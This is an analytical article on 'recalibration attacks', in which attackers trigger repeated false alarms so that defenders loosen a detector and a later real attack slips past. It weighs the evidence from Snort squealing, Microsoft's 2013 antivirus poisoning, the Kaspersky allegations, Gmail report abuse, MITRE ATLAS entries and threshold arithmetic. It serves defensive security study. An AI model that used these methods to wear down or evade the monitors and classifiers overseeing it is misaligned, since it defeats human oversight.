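# Attacks that use repeated false alarms to make a detector recalibrate

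## What a recalibration attack is

In a recalibration attack, the attacker deliberately causes false alarms in a detector, waits for the people in charge to adjust it, and then carries out a real attack that the adjusted detector lets through. The detector might be a spam filter, an antivirus program, an intrusion detector on a company network, or a classifier that screens what people type into a chatbot. All of these sometimes flag harmless events. When that happens too often, the people in charge require stronger evidence before an alert, write an exception, or retrain the model. "Recalibration attack" is a working label, since the idea has no settled name.

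Steve Grobman, then chief technology officer of Intel's security business, gave journalists two versions of the idea around the end of 2016. In the one reported in TechCentral.ie's *Hackers go around AI with flooding, poisoning and social engineering* (2016), a cyclist rides past a house every day for a month and sets off its motion detector, apparently by accident. The owners switch the detector off or turn it down, and the cyclist breaks in. Grobman said the same approach is called "flooding" when used against machine-learning systems.

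He called the other version "raising the noise floor" in SecurityWeek's *Machine Learning Will Improve The Probability of a Successful Attack*. Milligan (2014), in *Above the Noise Floor*, had already defined the noise floor as the percentage of false alarms and missed attacks that a defender accepts as normal. Grobman's attacker raises that level by bombarding a network with harmless events of the kind that machine-learning detectors look for, and the defender then has to make the model less sensitive. The attacker can also make the harmless events resemble a planned attack, so that the detector becomes less sensitive to that attack in particular. TechCentral.ie gives the example that malware writers could release many legitimate programs that share the traits of a malicious one they plan to write later.

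Both sources are press interviews, and neither includes a named incident in which anyone did this. According to SecurityWeek, Grobman expected the technique to spread from simulated contests between attacking and defending teams to real life. His claim is therefore a hypothesis about how defenders behave, and it has to be split into separate claims before anyone can check it.

### Why false alarms outnumber true ones

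A detector gives each event a score and raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. Simpler detectors give a verdict without a score. A false alarm is an alert on a harmless event, and the detection rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alert. The alert budget is the number of alerts the defender is able or willing to examine in a day.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Suppose the detector catches both and also raises 100 false alarms.

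| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real attacks | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless events | 100 | 99,898 | 99,998 |
| All events | 102 | 99,898 | 100,000 |

This detector is superb by the usual measures, with a detection rate of 100% and a false alarm on only one harmless event in a thousand. But the person at the desk sees only the alerts in the first column, and just 2 of those 102, or about 2%, are real. Axelsson comments that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

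The general formula is Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the share of events that are attacks, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of harmless events that raise an alert. Then

share of alerts that are real = *p·d* / (*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*).

Here *p* is 0.00002, so false alarms far outnumber real detections unless *f* is tiny. Even with perfect detection, *f* has to fall to about one in 100,000 before two alerts in three are real. At that value of *f*, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of alerts that are real only from 66% to 58%, while raising *f* a hundredfold instead reduces it to 2%.

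An attacker who can cause false alarms can therefore lower the share of alerts that are real, which matters most in the defender's daily work. If the attacker uses chaff (harmless events made to set off alerts) to add 900 alerts to the table above, that share drops to 2 in 1,002. The detector still catches both intrusions, but Axelsson's installation has a single security officer, who probably has other duties. If that officer can examine 100 alerts a day, nine in ten now go unread unless somebody makes the detector raise fewer alerts.

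Axelsson's figures are assumptions, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide measured ones in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. They analysed 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 at the security operations center of an American supercomputing facility, the unit that handles its alerts. They tied 1,114 alerts, about 0.01%, to successful attacks. One break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, which would be nearly all of those. Automatic blocking handled 44.9% of all alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. The facility's network is unusually open, and the researchers do not expect its numbers to hold everywhere, but the imbalance there is worse than the one Axelsson assumed.

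### Three ways to adjust a detector

Recalibration means any change that a defender makes to a detector because of its errors. A better rule can remove false alarms and keep every true one, so recalibration doesn't have to weaken the detector. The attacker is counting on a change that also removes true alarms, and the defender can make that change in three places.

The simplest setting to recalibrate is the detector's threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms but also lets some attacks go undetected. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021), which deals with sensors in control systems, notes that a higher threshold lets an attacker do more harm without being detected.

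An exclusion is narrower. It is a condition added to a detection rule that stops the rule from alerting when the condition is met. One analyst told Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, about a client that sells a piece of furniture called a "drop table". The same words form a database command that deletes data, which attackers try to insert into websites, so every sale set off an alert. The analyst could not simply turn the rule off. An obvious exclusion would stop the rule from alerting on text from the order page, but the rule would then also miss attacks sent through that page.

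Finally, retraining changes the model itself. The defender trains it on new examples, including past false alarms labeled "harmless", and this moves the boundary between harmless and malicious. Defenders have good reason to retrain even when nobody is attacking, because companies install new software, people write different emails, and a model that fitted last year's data fits this year's less well. This change over time, in the data or in the relation between data and labels, is called concept drift.

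Adversarial drift is drift that an attacker produces on purpose. Most learning methods assume that a model will meet data from the same distribution as its training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) observe in *The security of machine learning* that real data often violate this assumption anyway, and that an attacker with some control over the data can easily break it. Grobman contrasted security with hurricane forecasting, where water does not begin to evaporate differently because the forecasts have improved. In security, an adversary wants the model to fail. Adversarial and ordinary drift can look identical in the data. An office program that starts to contact two hundred machines after an update leaves much the same log entries as one that an intruder has set to do so.

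### The attack as an argument

Put as an argument, the recalibration attack needs four premises:

1. The attacker can cause false alarms cheaply. (With rule-based intrusion detectors, the practice has the name "squealing".)
2. The defender responds by loosening the detector.
3. The loosened region, meaning the events that used to raise an alert and no longer do, contains the later attack.
4. Nobody notices or reverses the change before that attack arrives.

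If all four hold, the later attack raises no alert.

The cyclist example shows how much the attack depends on each premise. To cause the false alarms, he has to ride past every day and risk someone remembering his face. TechCentral.ie itself remarks that a person would grow wary of a man who rides past at two every morning and throws a rock to set off the alarm. The owners might install a camera instead of making the detector less sensitive. They might also turn the detector down only enough to ignore a bicycle in the street, so it could still catch a man at the window, who is much closer. And they might turn it up again after a quiet month.

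"Raising the noise floor" is meant to solve the third of these difficulties. When the false alarms resemble the planned attack, a small, sensible-looking adjustment may be enough to make the detector miss it. However, the attacker must know in advance how the attack will register on the detector, and must find harmless events that register the same way.

The attack works only if all four premises hold, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each premise had a four-in-five chance of holding, given the ones before it, the attack would succeed about two times in five. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the actual chances. However, an attacker who needs almost no resources to produce chaff can try again, or can try many defenders at once. The following sections test the four premises against the evidence.

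### Evasion, silent poisoning and plain flooding

Three better-known attacks resemble this one closely enough to cause confusion.

An attacker who evades a detector changes the attack and leaves the detector as it is. For example, a spammer might replace telltale words with rarer synonyms. In a recalibration attack, the spammer can keep the telltale words, because repeated false alarms have already made the filter recalibrate to let them through.

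Poisoning means corrupting a model through the data it trains or updates on. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly detection, gives a toy example. A detector keeps updating its threshold from recent data, and an attacker feeds it values that stay inside the accepted range but are far enough from the usual ones to gradually raise the threshold, until the real attack falls below it. No alert goes off at any stage, so no analyst has to make a decision.

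Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, analysed a detector that retrains only on events it has classed as normal. Silent poisoning works on such a detector, but slowly. Chaff has no direct effect, because an event that raises an alert doesn't enter the training data unless somebody reviews the alert, calls it false and passes the event back as a harmless example. A recalibration attack that works through retraining therefore depends on the defender correcting the detector's errors, which silent poisoning does not need.

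Flooding in the ordinary sense aims to exhaust the analysts. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps public catalogues of attack techniques, describes it in an entry called *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*. The attacker drives up the number of detections so that analysts waste time reviewing and correcting them. The entry also covers AI agents, which an attacker can load with trivial actions that each need human approval. It doesn't mention recalibration. Grobman makes the two harder to tell apart by calling his own idea "flooding", and so does TechCentral.ie by putting it next to denial-of-service attacks that merely tie up resources.

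Plain flooding leaves the detector as sensitive as before. The real attack still triggers an alert, but the alert sits in a queue that nobody has time to read. The theft of card data from the retailer Target in 2013 went roughly this way, although without any flooding. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the malware detector raised an alarm, which one team passed on and another ignored. An investigator can find such an alert afterwards, but not after a successful recalibration attack, because the detector has become less sensitive and never raises one.

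### Where it falls in the standard taxonomy

The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues also classifies attacks on learning systems along three axes, and a lot of later work builds on this classification. The first axis is influence. Causative attacks alter training through control over the training data, while exploratory attacks leave training alone and look for what the detector already misses. The second axis is the kind of damage. An integrity attack gets intrusions classed as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors, whether false alarms or missed intrusions, that the system becomes useless. The third axis runs from attacks with one particular target to indiscriminate ones.

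A recalibration attack fits badly on the first two axes. On the first axis, it is causative if the false alarms lead to retraining. If they instead lead a person to raise the threshold or add an exclusion by hand, the attacker has influenced no training data. The attacker may also have to probe the detector first to learn which harmless events set it off, and probing is exploratory. On the second axis, the attack begins with false alarms, the typical means of an availability attack, and ends with a missed intrusion, which is an integrity violation.

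The 2006 paper nearly describes a recalibration attack. It states that an availability attack may serve to force an administrator to disable the detector. This matches Grobman's example of the cyclist up to the burglary, but the paper does not discuss how an attacker could then exploit the disabled detector.

The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues comes closest to his second version, in a hypothetical case titled "The spam foretold". A spammer plans a message that reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Beforehand he sends harmless mail made of the same words in another order, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts single words cannot tell the two apart, so if it retrains on the harmless mail, it learns to accept the spam. The main limitation, according to the paper, is that the filter must retrain before the campaign begins. The case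 differs from a recalibration attack only in that the early messages need not raise any alarm. It would be one if the filter blocked those messages and users rescued them from the spam folder.

The same paper models attack and defense as a game in which each kind of error has a cost. The defender's high costs come from missed attacks in an integrity attack and from false alarms in an availability attack. A single round of the game can't represent an attacker who causes false alarms in order to get attacks missed later. The paper also allows for a repeated game, in which the players remember earlier rounds and care about the total cost, and a recalibration attack makes sense only in that version.

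Later classifications keep the earlier distinctions. The current reference is a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency (2025). According to the OECD's summary, it groups attackers' goals under availability, integrity and privacy, and treats evasion and poisoning as separate classes of attack on predictive AI.

### Is the alert on a pointless port scan false?

A port scan is a series of connection attempts that reveals which services a machine offers. Suppose an attacker scans a network only to trigger alerts and doesn't plan to use the results. The detector is set to alert on scans, so it seems to have been right to raise an alert.

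This mostly fits the terms used in the research literature. Yang and colleagues reserve "false positive" for benign activity that a detector mistakes for an attack. They use "benign triggers" for alerts that correctly match their rule but have a legitimate business explanation, and "attack attempts" for attacks that fail. A scan made as chaff is closest to an "attack attempt". It has no business explanation, but it is not quite a failed attack either, since it achieves its only purpose. Alahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work that used "irrelevant positives" for correctly identified attacks that fail, and they insist that malicious activity still caused these alerts.

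A false alarm is better defined by harm, as above, than by detector error. The scan damages nothing, so its alert counts as a false alarm. If "false" meant that the detector erred, the alert would not count, and a recalibration attack built on scans would fall outside its own definition. The defender recalibrates because alerts take up time and lead nowhere, which is as true of alerts about pointless scans as of alerts from a misfiring rule. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed also used the term this way. One of them put false positives at 99% of alarms, and the researchers concluded that most of these were benign triggers.

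But a defender can count the alert as false without loosening anything. Scans made up 96.7% of the attack attempts that the supercomputing facility blocked automatically, and it responded mainly by blocking the sender, which leaves the rule intact. It also merged many scanning alerts from one address into a single summary, which reduced the number of alerts but lost the list of machines that the attacker had scanned.

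The defender also cannot easily tell whose scan it is. The most persistent "attacker" in the facility's records, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it. The intruder behind the November 2021 break-in had also scanned the network, on five days about a month earlier. Those scans reached at least 175 machines, including the one he later took over, but raised only five alerts, too few to draw attention.

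## How attackers cause false alarms on purpose, and what has been seen in practice

The claim that attackers can cause false alarms has the strongest evidence of the four premises, and much of that evidence dates from 2001. That year, Patton, Yurcik and Doss reported in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS* that they could set off nearly any alarm they chose in Snort, a free program that monitors networks for intrusions.

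Snort checks packets, the small units in which computers send data, against rules that anyone can read. Each rule lists features such as the addresses a packet travels between or a string of characters inside it, and Snort raises an alert if a packet has all of them. One rule in the paper is meant to detect NetBus, a program that lets an intruder control somebody else's computer. It triggers an alert when a machine inside the network accepts an outside connection on port 12345, a numbered channel associated with NetBus. The rule doesn't check whether NetBus is running, so any packet that matches it will trigger an alert.

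Patton and colleagues wrote a program that builds such packets and tried it on version 1.6.3 of Snort. It reproduced almost every pattern in the rule files and could trigger several hundred different alarms, one after another or all at once. They named the technique "squealing", after the noise of an upset pig, because Snort's logo is a pig. They did not release the program. They tested no other detector, but thought it highly likely that many other products had the same weakness. They said that detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like would need a separate study.

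Attackers also had more and more alarms to imitate, because a detector needs more rules as people discover more attacks. The paper cites one security company that reported 5 new attacks in June 1998 and 77 in June 2000.

Patton and colleagues listed five uses for squealing. An attacker could hide a real intrusion among false alarms, or forge the sender's address so that an innocent party appears to be attacking. Enough false alarms would also discredit the detector's logs as evidence. The attacker could feed misleading data to a detector that learns, especially during training. The fifth use, a "target conditioning attack", is the recalibration attack that Grobman described to journalists some fifteen years later.

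### Target conditioning

Defenders often filter out false alarms by comparing new alarms with earlier ones that turned out to be harmless. An attacker therefore repeats some activity, A, on the target's network. The administrator investigates A, finds nothing wrong and flags it as a false positive. Once the target has learned to ignore A, the attacker uses A to exploit a vulnerability.

Three of the four premises are explicit here: the attacker causes the alarms, the administrator filters them out, and the filter covers the later attack because the chaff and the attack are the same activity. The fourth, that nobody reverses the change in time, is unstated.

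Patton and colleagues do not explain how the same activity can be harmless when the administrator investigates it and harmful afterwards. The attacker may switch targets. Suppose the attacker sends a web server a request that would break into one brand of server software, but this server runs another brand. The detector raises an alert, and the administrator finds that the request did nothing. If the administrator then filters out that alert for the whole network, the attacker can send the same request to a machine that does run the vulnerable software. Alternatively, the filter may check only a port number and a few characters, while the damage depends on the rest of the packet.

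In both cases the attack works because the filter covers more than the administrator checked. If the administrator checked one server and filtered the alert only for that server, the attacker would have nothing to exploit.

The description also combines habit with recalibration. The administrator first becomes "accustomed" to activity A, but the alert stays in place, as it does in plain flooding. Recalibration happens only when the administrator flags A as a false positive and the filter removes the alert from then on. Patton and colleagues compare squealing to the story of the boy who cried wolf, and they add that the boy may not even recognize the wolf when it appears, which describes the filter much better than the habit.

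The experiment on Snort tested neither version, since it involved no administrator, no filter and no later intrusion. It shows that an attacker can produce activity A in several hundred forms. The later steps of the attack rest on plausible assumptions about how administrators behave.

### Connection tracking and its limits

Squealing was easy because Snort examined each packet on its own, which saved processing time. A single forged packet could therefore set off an alarm meant to indicate a whole conversation between two machines. Patton and colleagues proposed using two remedies together.

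The more powerful one was to have the detector track the state of each connection. Much internet traffic uses a protocol called TCP, in which two machines exchange three opening packets before they send any data. A detector that tracks this exchange can ignore a lone forged packet that belongs to no real connection. It can also check the direction of traffic. The NetBus rule matches a reply from a machine inside the network, so a sensor inside the firewall should register that reply before a sensor outside does. If an outsider forges the reply, the outside sensor should register it first.

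The other remedy was to change the detector's matching method at random while it runs, so that an attacker who knows the rules can no longer be sure of triggering an alarm. Patton and colleagues cautioned that some patterns may allow only one way of matching and that attackers would learn to adapt.

Snort's developers adopted connection tracking in version 1.8 in response to programs that automated the attack. Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain how this made the attack harder. Raising an alert now took at least three packets instead of one, and the attacker had to find a machine on the monitored network that would answer, which a firewall might prevent. The attacker also had to receive the answers, which made it harder to use a forged sender address, and the defender could block a real one.

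However, some attacks fit into a single packet, as Tedesco and Aickelin point out, so the rules for them have to ignore connection state. Some protocols also have no connections to track. For these, Patton and colleagues suggested that the detector wait for several signs before raising an alarm.

A larger gap is that many machines are supposed to accept connections from strangers. Anyone can connect to a company's public website and send a harmless request that contains the characters a rule looks for. Connection tracking can't prevent this false alarm, because the connection is real. An attacker who already controls a machine inside the network can also send traffic in the direction a rule expects. Connection tracking therefore stopped the easiest forgeries, but attackers can still cause false alarms on purpose.

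### Why Stick was the wrong tool

In March 2001 the FBI's internet crime division warned about an unreleased program called Stick, and a media furore followed. According to Patton and colleagues, Stick imitated 450 attacks from random addresses within two seconds. Tedesco and Aickelin write that such a flood can fill the detector's storage, trigger alerts faster than the detector can send them, and bury the analyst in false information.

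Patton and colleagues were not very worried about Stick, because they expected competent administrators to recognize the attack and soon find countermeasures. They considered squealing more general and more insidious, because the attacker can keep it covert.

Plain flooding may still work after an administrator recognizes it, provided that the real intrusion is over before anyone has cleared the queue. A recalibration attack is very likely to fail once recognized, because an administrator who knows that somebody sent the alarms on purpose has no reason to conclude that the rules are too sensitive. The natural response is to block the senders or limit repeated alerts, neither of which changes the rules. When Tedesco and Aickelin replayed a flood recorded at a hacking contest, throttling cut the alerts from 300,741 to 696.

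An attacker who wants a detector recalibrated needs false alarms that seem to be caused by a badly written rule. They have to be frequent enough to annoy staff and ordinary enough that nobody suspects an attacker. At the supercomputing facility that Yang and colleagues studied, 300 more alerts a day would have raised the number left after automatic blocking by only about 2%. If all 300 came from one rule that normally alerts twice a day, staff would soon want to fix that rule, though not necessarily by loosening it.

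### What the attacker has to know

Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues, in *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures*, give a neat way to state what causing a false alarm involves. Take one kind of attack. Let *A* be the set of all event sequences in which that attack succeeds, and let *S* be the set of all event sequences that match the detector's rule for it. If the rule were perfect, the two sets would be the same. In practice they only overlap, which leaves two kinds of error:

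- sequences in *A* but outside *S* are attacks that evade the detector;
- sequences in *S* but outside *A* are false alarms, and sending them deliberately is what the paper calls "over-stimulation".

A recalibration attack combines the two. The attacker sends chaff from the part of *S* outside *A* until the defender replaces *S* with a smaller set, *S′*. The attack then succeeds undetected if it lies in both *A* and *S* but outside *S′*.

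A rule generally raises an alert only when all of its conditions hold. An attacker can evade the rule by breaking one condition but must satisfy every condition to trigger it, so building a false alarm from nothing takes more knowledge of the rule than evading it does. False alarms are easier to build when a rule checks for circumstantial evidence, as many do. Mutz and colleagues give the example of a rule that alerts on any packet above a certain length sent to a certain port. Harmless packets can easily meet those conditions.

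An attacker can also cause false alarms without reading the detection rule, by sending a well-known attack that detectors are bound to recognize to a machine that is immune to it. The attack triggers an alert but does no damage. A pointless port scan works the same way.

When the rules are public, an attacker mainly needs time to read them. Patton and colleagues began work in the autumn of 2000 and had preliminary results by January 2001. Stick and a similar program, Snot, read Snort's rules directly. An attacker cannot learn from the public rules how a particular defender has changed them.

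Makers of commercial detectors often kept their rules secret, partly to stop competitors from copying them, and claimed that secrecy also protected against evasion and false alarms. Mutz and colleagues tested this claim by running a copy of the detector, feeding it harmless and malicious traffic, and recording each processor instruction to find the check that led to an alert. With this method they got a working attack past RealSecure, a commercial product. The work required expertise, since their recording program had to interpret a significant part of the Intel instruction set, and an attacker would also need a copy of the product. Their case study covers only evasion of one commercial product, but they extend the conclusion to false alarms because knowing the rules helps with both. That seems right, though an attacker who wants to cause a false alarm must recover the whole rule and not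 just one weak condition.

A learned model raises an alarm when an input's score *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *t*, so there is no list of conditions for an attacker to recover. An attacker evades the model by altering a malicious input until *s*(*x*) falls to *t* or below, and causes a false alarm by altering a harmless input until *s*(*x*) rises above *t*. Because only the direction of the search differs, methods developed for evasion can in principle also be used to cause false alarms.

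The effort the search takes depends on the attacker's access to the model. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes three methods. An attacker with a full copy of the model can calculate which changes move the score, and this works best. An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the results needs many more attempts and succeeds less often, and the defender may be watching. An attacker can also train a substitute model, craft inputs on it, and hope they work on the real one. The catalogue has another entry for altering inputs by hand through trial and error, which is the only one of these methods that MITRE lists as part of a real incident.

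Where the model runs also affects how easily attackers can test files against it, as Parikh, Stewart and Treit of Microsoft's Defender antivirus team discussed at the Black Hat security conference in 2018. A model on the customer's own computer works without a network connection, but an attacker can test files against it unnoticed for as long as necessary. Attackers can't test files privately against a model in the cloud.

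A recalibration attacker has to find chaff that resembles the planned attack and also know when to strike. An attacker who can't query the live detector has no easy way to tell whether the defender has adjusted anything, and may only find out for certain by launching the real attack.

### MITRE's ratings

In September 2025 MITRE began rating how well established each technique in its catalogue is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident.

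MITRE's entry on spamming an AI system with chaff data (AML.T0046) has the lowest rating, "Feasible", while "Erode AI Model Integrity" (AML.T0031) has the highest. In the latter, the attacker uses adversarial inputs to degrade a model's performance so that people lose confidence in it over time. MITRE says the victim may also waste time and money trying to fix the system and doing its work by hand.

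The reference to fixing the system is the closest either entry comes to mentioning recalibration. MITRE treats the fix as a burden on the victim but does not consider that a bad fix could let an attacker in. That entry covers any loss of performance, including missed attacks, so its "Realized" rating is not evidence that anyone has used false alarms. The "Feasible" rating for chaff looks cautious given what happened to antivirus companies in 2012 and 2013.

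### Poisoned files at Microsoft, 2013

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began reporting three harmless programs as malicious: a Brother printer installer, an Epson service, and a small utility. Jia and Batchelder, who both worked for Microsoft, write in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (2013) that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours.

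Microsoft traced the cause to an attack on its automatic systems a day earlier. The talk slides *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describe the method. The attacker took clean files and inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus products search for. The attacker then submitted the altered files to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products and shares them with the products' makers. The submissions went through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Microsoft's automation classified the files as disguised malware and generated a detection pattern from the clean part of their code. The genuine programs contained the same code, so they matched too.

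About 300 such files arrived between 6 March and 12 April. A second series of some 2,000 junk files began in late April, and these seemed designed to share a digital fingerprint with other files. One of them almost caused another false alarm. Two of the attacker's files were in the test set that AV-Test, an independent laboratory, used to compare products that August.

This is strong evidence for the first premise, because a company is describing its own failure, with dates and product names, and the false alarms occurred on customers' computers. The evidence on motive is much weaker. Batchelder and Jia label the attacker's goals as "assumed". They thought the attacker was mapping weaknesses in the automation and the detection patterns. They feared the attacker would next make an antivirus product block a chosen victim's files, but they marked that stage as future.

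Microsoft recalibrated its detector because an attacker had caused false alarms, and in a limited sense the detector became narrower. When Microsoft recognized a file as a doctored copy of a clean one, it stopped generating "proactive" patterns and used only "static" ones. It also tightened the static patterns to require the same SHA-1 value, a fingerprint that changes if the underlying data change at all. A stricter match prevents false alarms, but it also makes it easier for an altered copy of real malware to escape that pattern.

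But the Microsoft case does not fit the second premise well in the form the recalibration attack needs. Microsoft knew it was under attack when it made the changes, and it aimed them at the attacker's doctored files and at a known flaw in the patterns. It also began to monitor incoming data for anomalies and stopped giving files credit for detections by other companies. Nothing in the talk suggests that malware later went undetected as a result.

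### The allegations against Kaspersky

In *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, a Reuters report, Menn (2015) described accusations by two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab, the Moscow antivirus company. They said the company had spent more than a decade tricking rival products into flagging harmless files. According to them, its engineers injected bad code into common programs and sent the results anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rivals would also flag the original programs. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The two former employees also said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to retaliate against smaller companies that he thought were copying his software.

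Dark Reading's *Reuters* (2015), which summarizes the report, puts the peak of the alleged campaign between 2009 and 2013, a period that includes the attack on Microsoft. However, ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* notes that Microsoft and AVG had spoken of deliberately caused false alarms before, without ever blaming anyone in particular.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) stated that it had never run any secret campaign to cause false alarms at competitors, and called such actions "unethical, dishonest and illegal". When Reuters asked about emails later that month, the company replied that the emails might not be legitimate and repeated its denial (Kaspersky Lab, 2015). The charge therefore remains an allegation. Even if it is true, the motive was commercial, and the former employees did not claim that anyone was trying to get malware past the rivals' products.

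Kaspersky Lab publicized a related experiment in 2010. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reports that a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky's product detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared the files dangerous. Boris Sharov, head of the rival company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity about a similar test with slightly modified clean files. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of all products did a week later, although Dr.Web's never did.

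These experiments suggest that causing a false alarm can take very little effort. When companies copy each other's verdicts, an attacker needs to plant only one verdict and doesn't need to know any company's rules. The Microsoft case casts some doubt on Sharov's argument that a company that analyses every file itself would never be fooled this way, because Microsoft's own automation produced the faulty pattern.

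Eugene Kaspersky also said that his company had been a victim. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015), he writes that in November 2012 the company's products wrongly flagged the games platform Steam, the game center of the Russian portal Mail.ru and the Chinese messaging program QQ. Over the preceding months, the company had received several dozen copies of these programs with malicious code added, and had stored them in its database as malware. When the real makers released updates, the new versions were similar enough to the stored copies to set off the detector. The company then "upgraded" its detection algorithms to avoid such detections.

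Kaspersky's account supports the second premise a little better than Microsoft's does, because attackers caused false alarms and the defender changed the detector so that it would stop flagging files of that kind. But Kaspersky doesn't say whether the upgrade made any real malware harder to detect, and it could have only removed false alarms.

He also reports that companies met privately in 2013 to work out who was responsible, but reached no conclusion. One theory was that another antivirus company had done it. Another was that a powerful unknown attacker wanted to adjust its malware to avoid detection by the main products. Read literally, the second theory describes ordinary evasion, although it sounds a lot like a recalibration attack. The attacker would be probing the detectors to change its own malware, and would not need the companies to change anything.

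### Gmail and Defender

Spammers have tried to exploit error correction more directly. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) gives Google's account of groups that reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts to shift Gmail's filter this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

These spammers did not need to cause any false alarms, because they could falsely report the filter's correct blocks as mistakes. This shortcut to the second premise is open to anyone who can get an account. It works only where users can correct the detector themselves, so it suits a mail service better than a company's intrusion detector. Bursztein calls these events attempts and doesn't report that any succeeded, but they show that real attackers think it worthwhile to corrupt the reports used to correct a detector.

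The same article describes the reverse trick, in which people abuse feedback systems to get legitimate content classified as abusive. Their reasons include revenge, harming a competitor and covering their tracks. This produces false alarms and requires no technical knowledge, but Bursztein does not connect it with a later attack.

In the Defender case from Black Hat, Parikh and colleagues describe artificial traffic that attackers designed to build a good reputation for a digital certificate, the electronic signature that identifies a program's publisher. The case involved no false alarms. The attackers had correctly guessed some of the main features that Microsoft's models relied on, including timing, traffic volume and the certificate. Microsoft noticed that its models were leaving an unusually large share of traffic unclassified. It then built additional models that used other features,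 and these removed the fake traffic from the training data.

This is an attempt at silent poisoning. It shows that the attackers were patient enough to prepare a detector in advance and had a fair idea of how it worked. It also counts against the fourth premise, since the defender noticed the manipulation and undid it. However, the defending company is more likely to present a case like this than one that nobody caught.

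### How much of the chain each case covers

| Account | Attacker caused false alarms | Defender loosened the detector | Later attack used the gap | Nobody noticed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batchelder and Jia on Microsoft | Documented by the victim | Partly, and knowingly | Not reported | No, Microsoft found the cause |
| Kaspersky on his own products | Reported by the victim | Changed it, effect on malware unknown | Not reported | No, the company investigated |
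| Menn on Kaspersky Lab | Alleged and denied | Not alleged | Not alleged | Not alleged |
| Bursztein on Gmail | No, spammers disputed correct verdicts | Attempted, no success reported | Not reported | No, Google saw the attempts |
| Parikh and colleagues on Defender | No, fake traffic built up a reputation | Attempted through training data | Not reported | No, Microsoft removed the traffic |

None of these cases shows the whole chain. The premises in the third column are the weakest, since no account describes an attack that got through because of an earlier adjustment to the detector.

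It is hard to judge how strongly this lack of reports suggests that recalibration attacks don't happen. To document a complete case, an investigator would have to connect an intrusion that triggered no alert with a change to the detector, possibly months earlier, and then connect that change with false alarms that looked like routine errors. Microsoft got no conclusive result even when it looked only for false alarms, which are easier to investigate because they leave a trace. After the 2013 attacks, it searched three months of records for signs that someone had already used its antivirus product as a weapon, and found six suspicious events.

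## How raising a threshold hides a later attack

No reported case covers the whole chain, but we can use simple arithmetic to work out how a higher threshold affects a later attack. The effect depends on how many false alarms the attacker can cause, how many alerts the defender will examine, and how the defender originally chose the threshold.

### Which thresholds an outsider can move

A defender can run the detector on traffic that seems harmless, set the threshold at a high quantile of the scores, and leave it there. The 99% quantile is the score that 99% of events do not exceed. *NOS-Gate* (Bilal, Tariq and Ahmed, 2026) does this for a detector on home internet gateways. The detector scores each connection every quarter of a second, and each connection's threshold is the 99% or 99.9% quantile of its scores over the first 2.4 hours. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya,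 2026) records 299 separate streams of harmless requests, takes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the third highest of those 299 values.

Events after calibration can't move either threshold, so an attacker would have to interfere during it. Tavakkoli and colleagues rule this out by generating their calibration traffic in a closed laboratory. Bilal and colleagues assume only that malicious behavior does not dominate the calibration period, which is too weak to protect a high quantile. Over 2.4 hours a connection gets 34,560 scores, and the 99.9% quantile leaves about 35 of them above the threshold. About nine seconds of odd-looking traffic would produce that many high scores, and a little more would push the threshold up into their range. The detector also suppresses alarms during this period, so nobody would see a warning.

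Other thresholds keep updating. *Hopper* (2021) describes a detector that its developers tested at the file-storage company Dropbox. It looks for intruders who move from machine to machine with stolen logins. When it can't determine whether a chain of logins involves a stolen one, it compares the chain's score with those of the past 30 days and raises an alert if the chain ranks among the 30 × *B* most suspicious, where *B* is the daily alert budget. With a budget of five, that means the top 150.

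Anyone whose logins enter that history can move the threshold. An intrusion by Dropbox's own team of mock attackers ranked 45th for its month, so about a hundred login chains that scored as more unusual would have pushed it out of the top 150. In live use the detector refreshes its history every night, so the threshold would have moved without anyone deciding to change it. However, the attacker would already need a working login inside the company, and each of those hundred chains could raise an alert that leads an analyst to that login.

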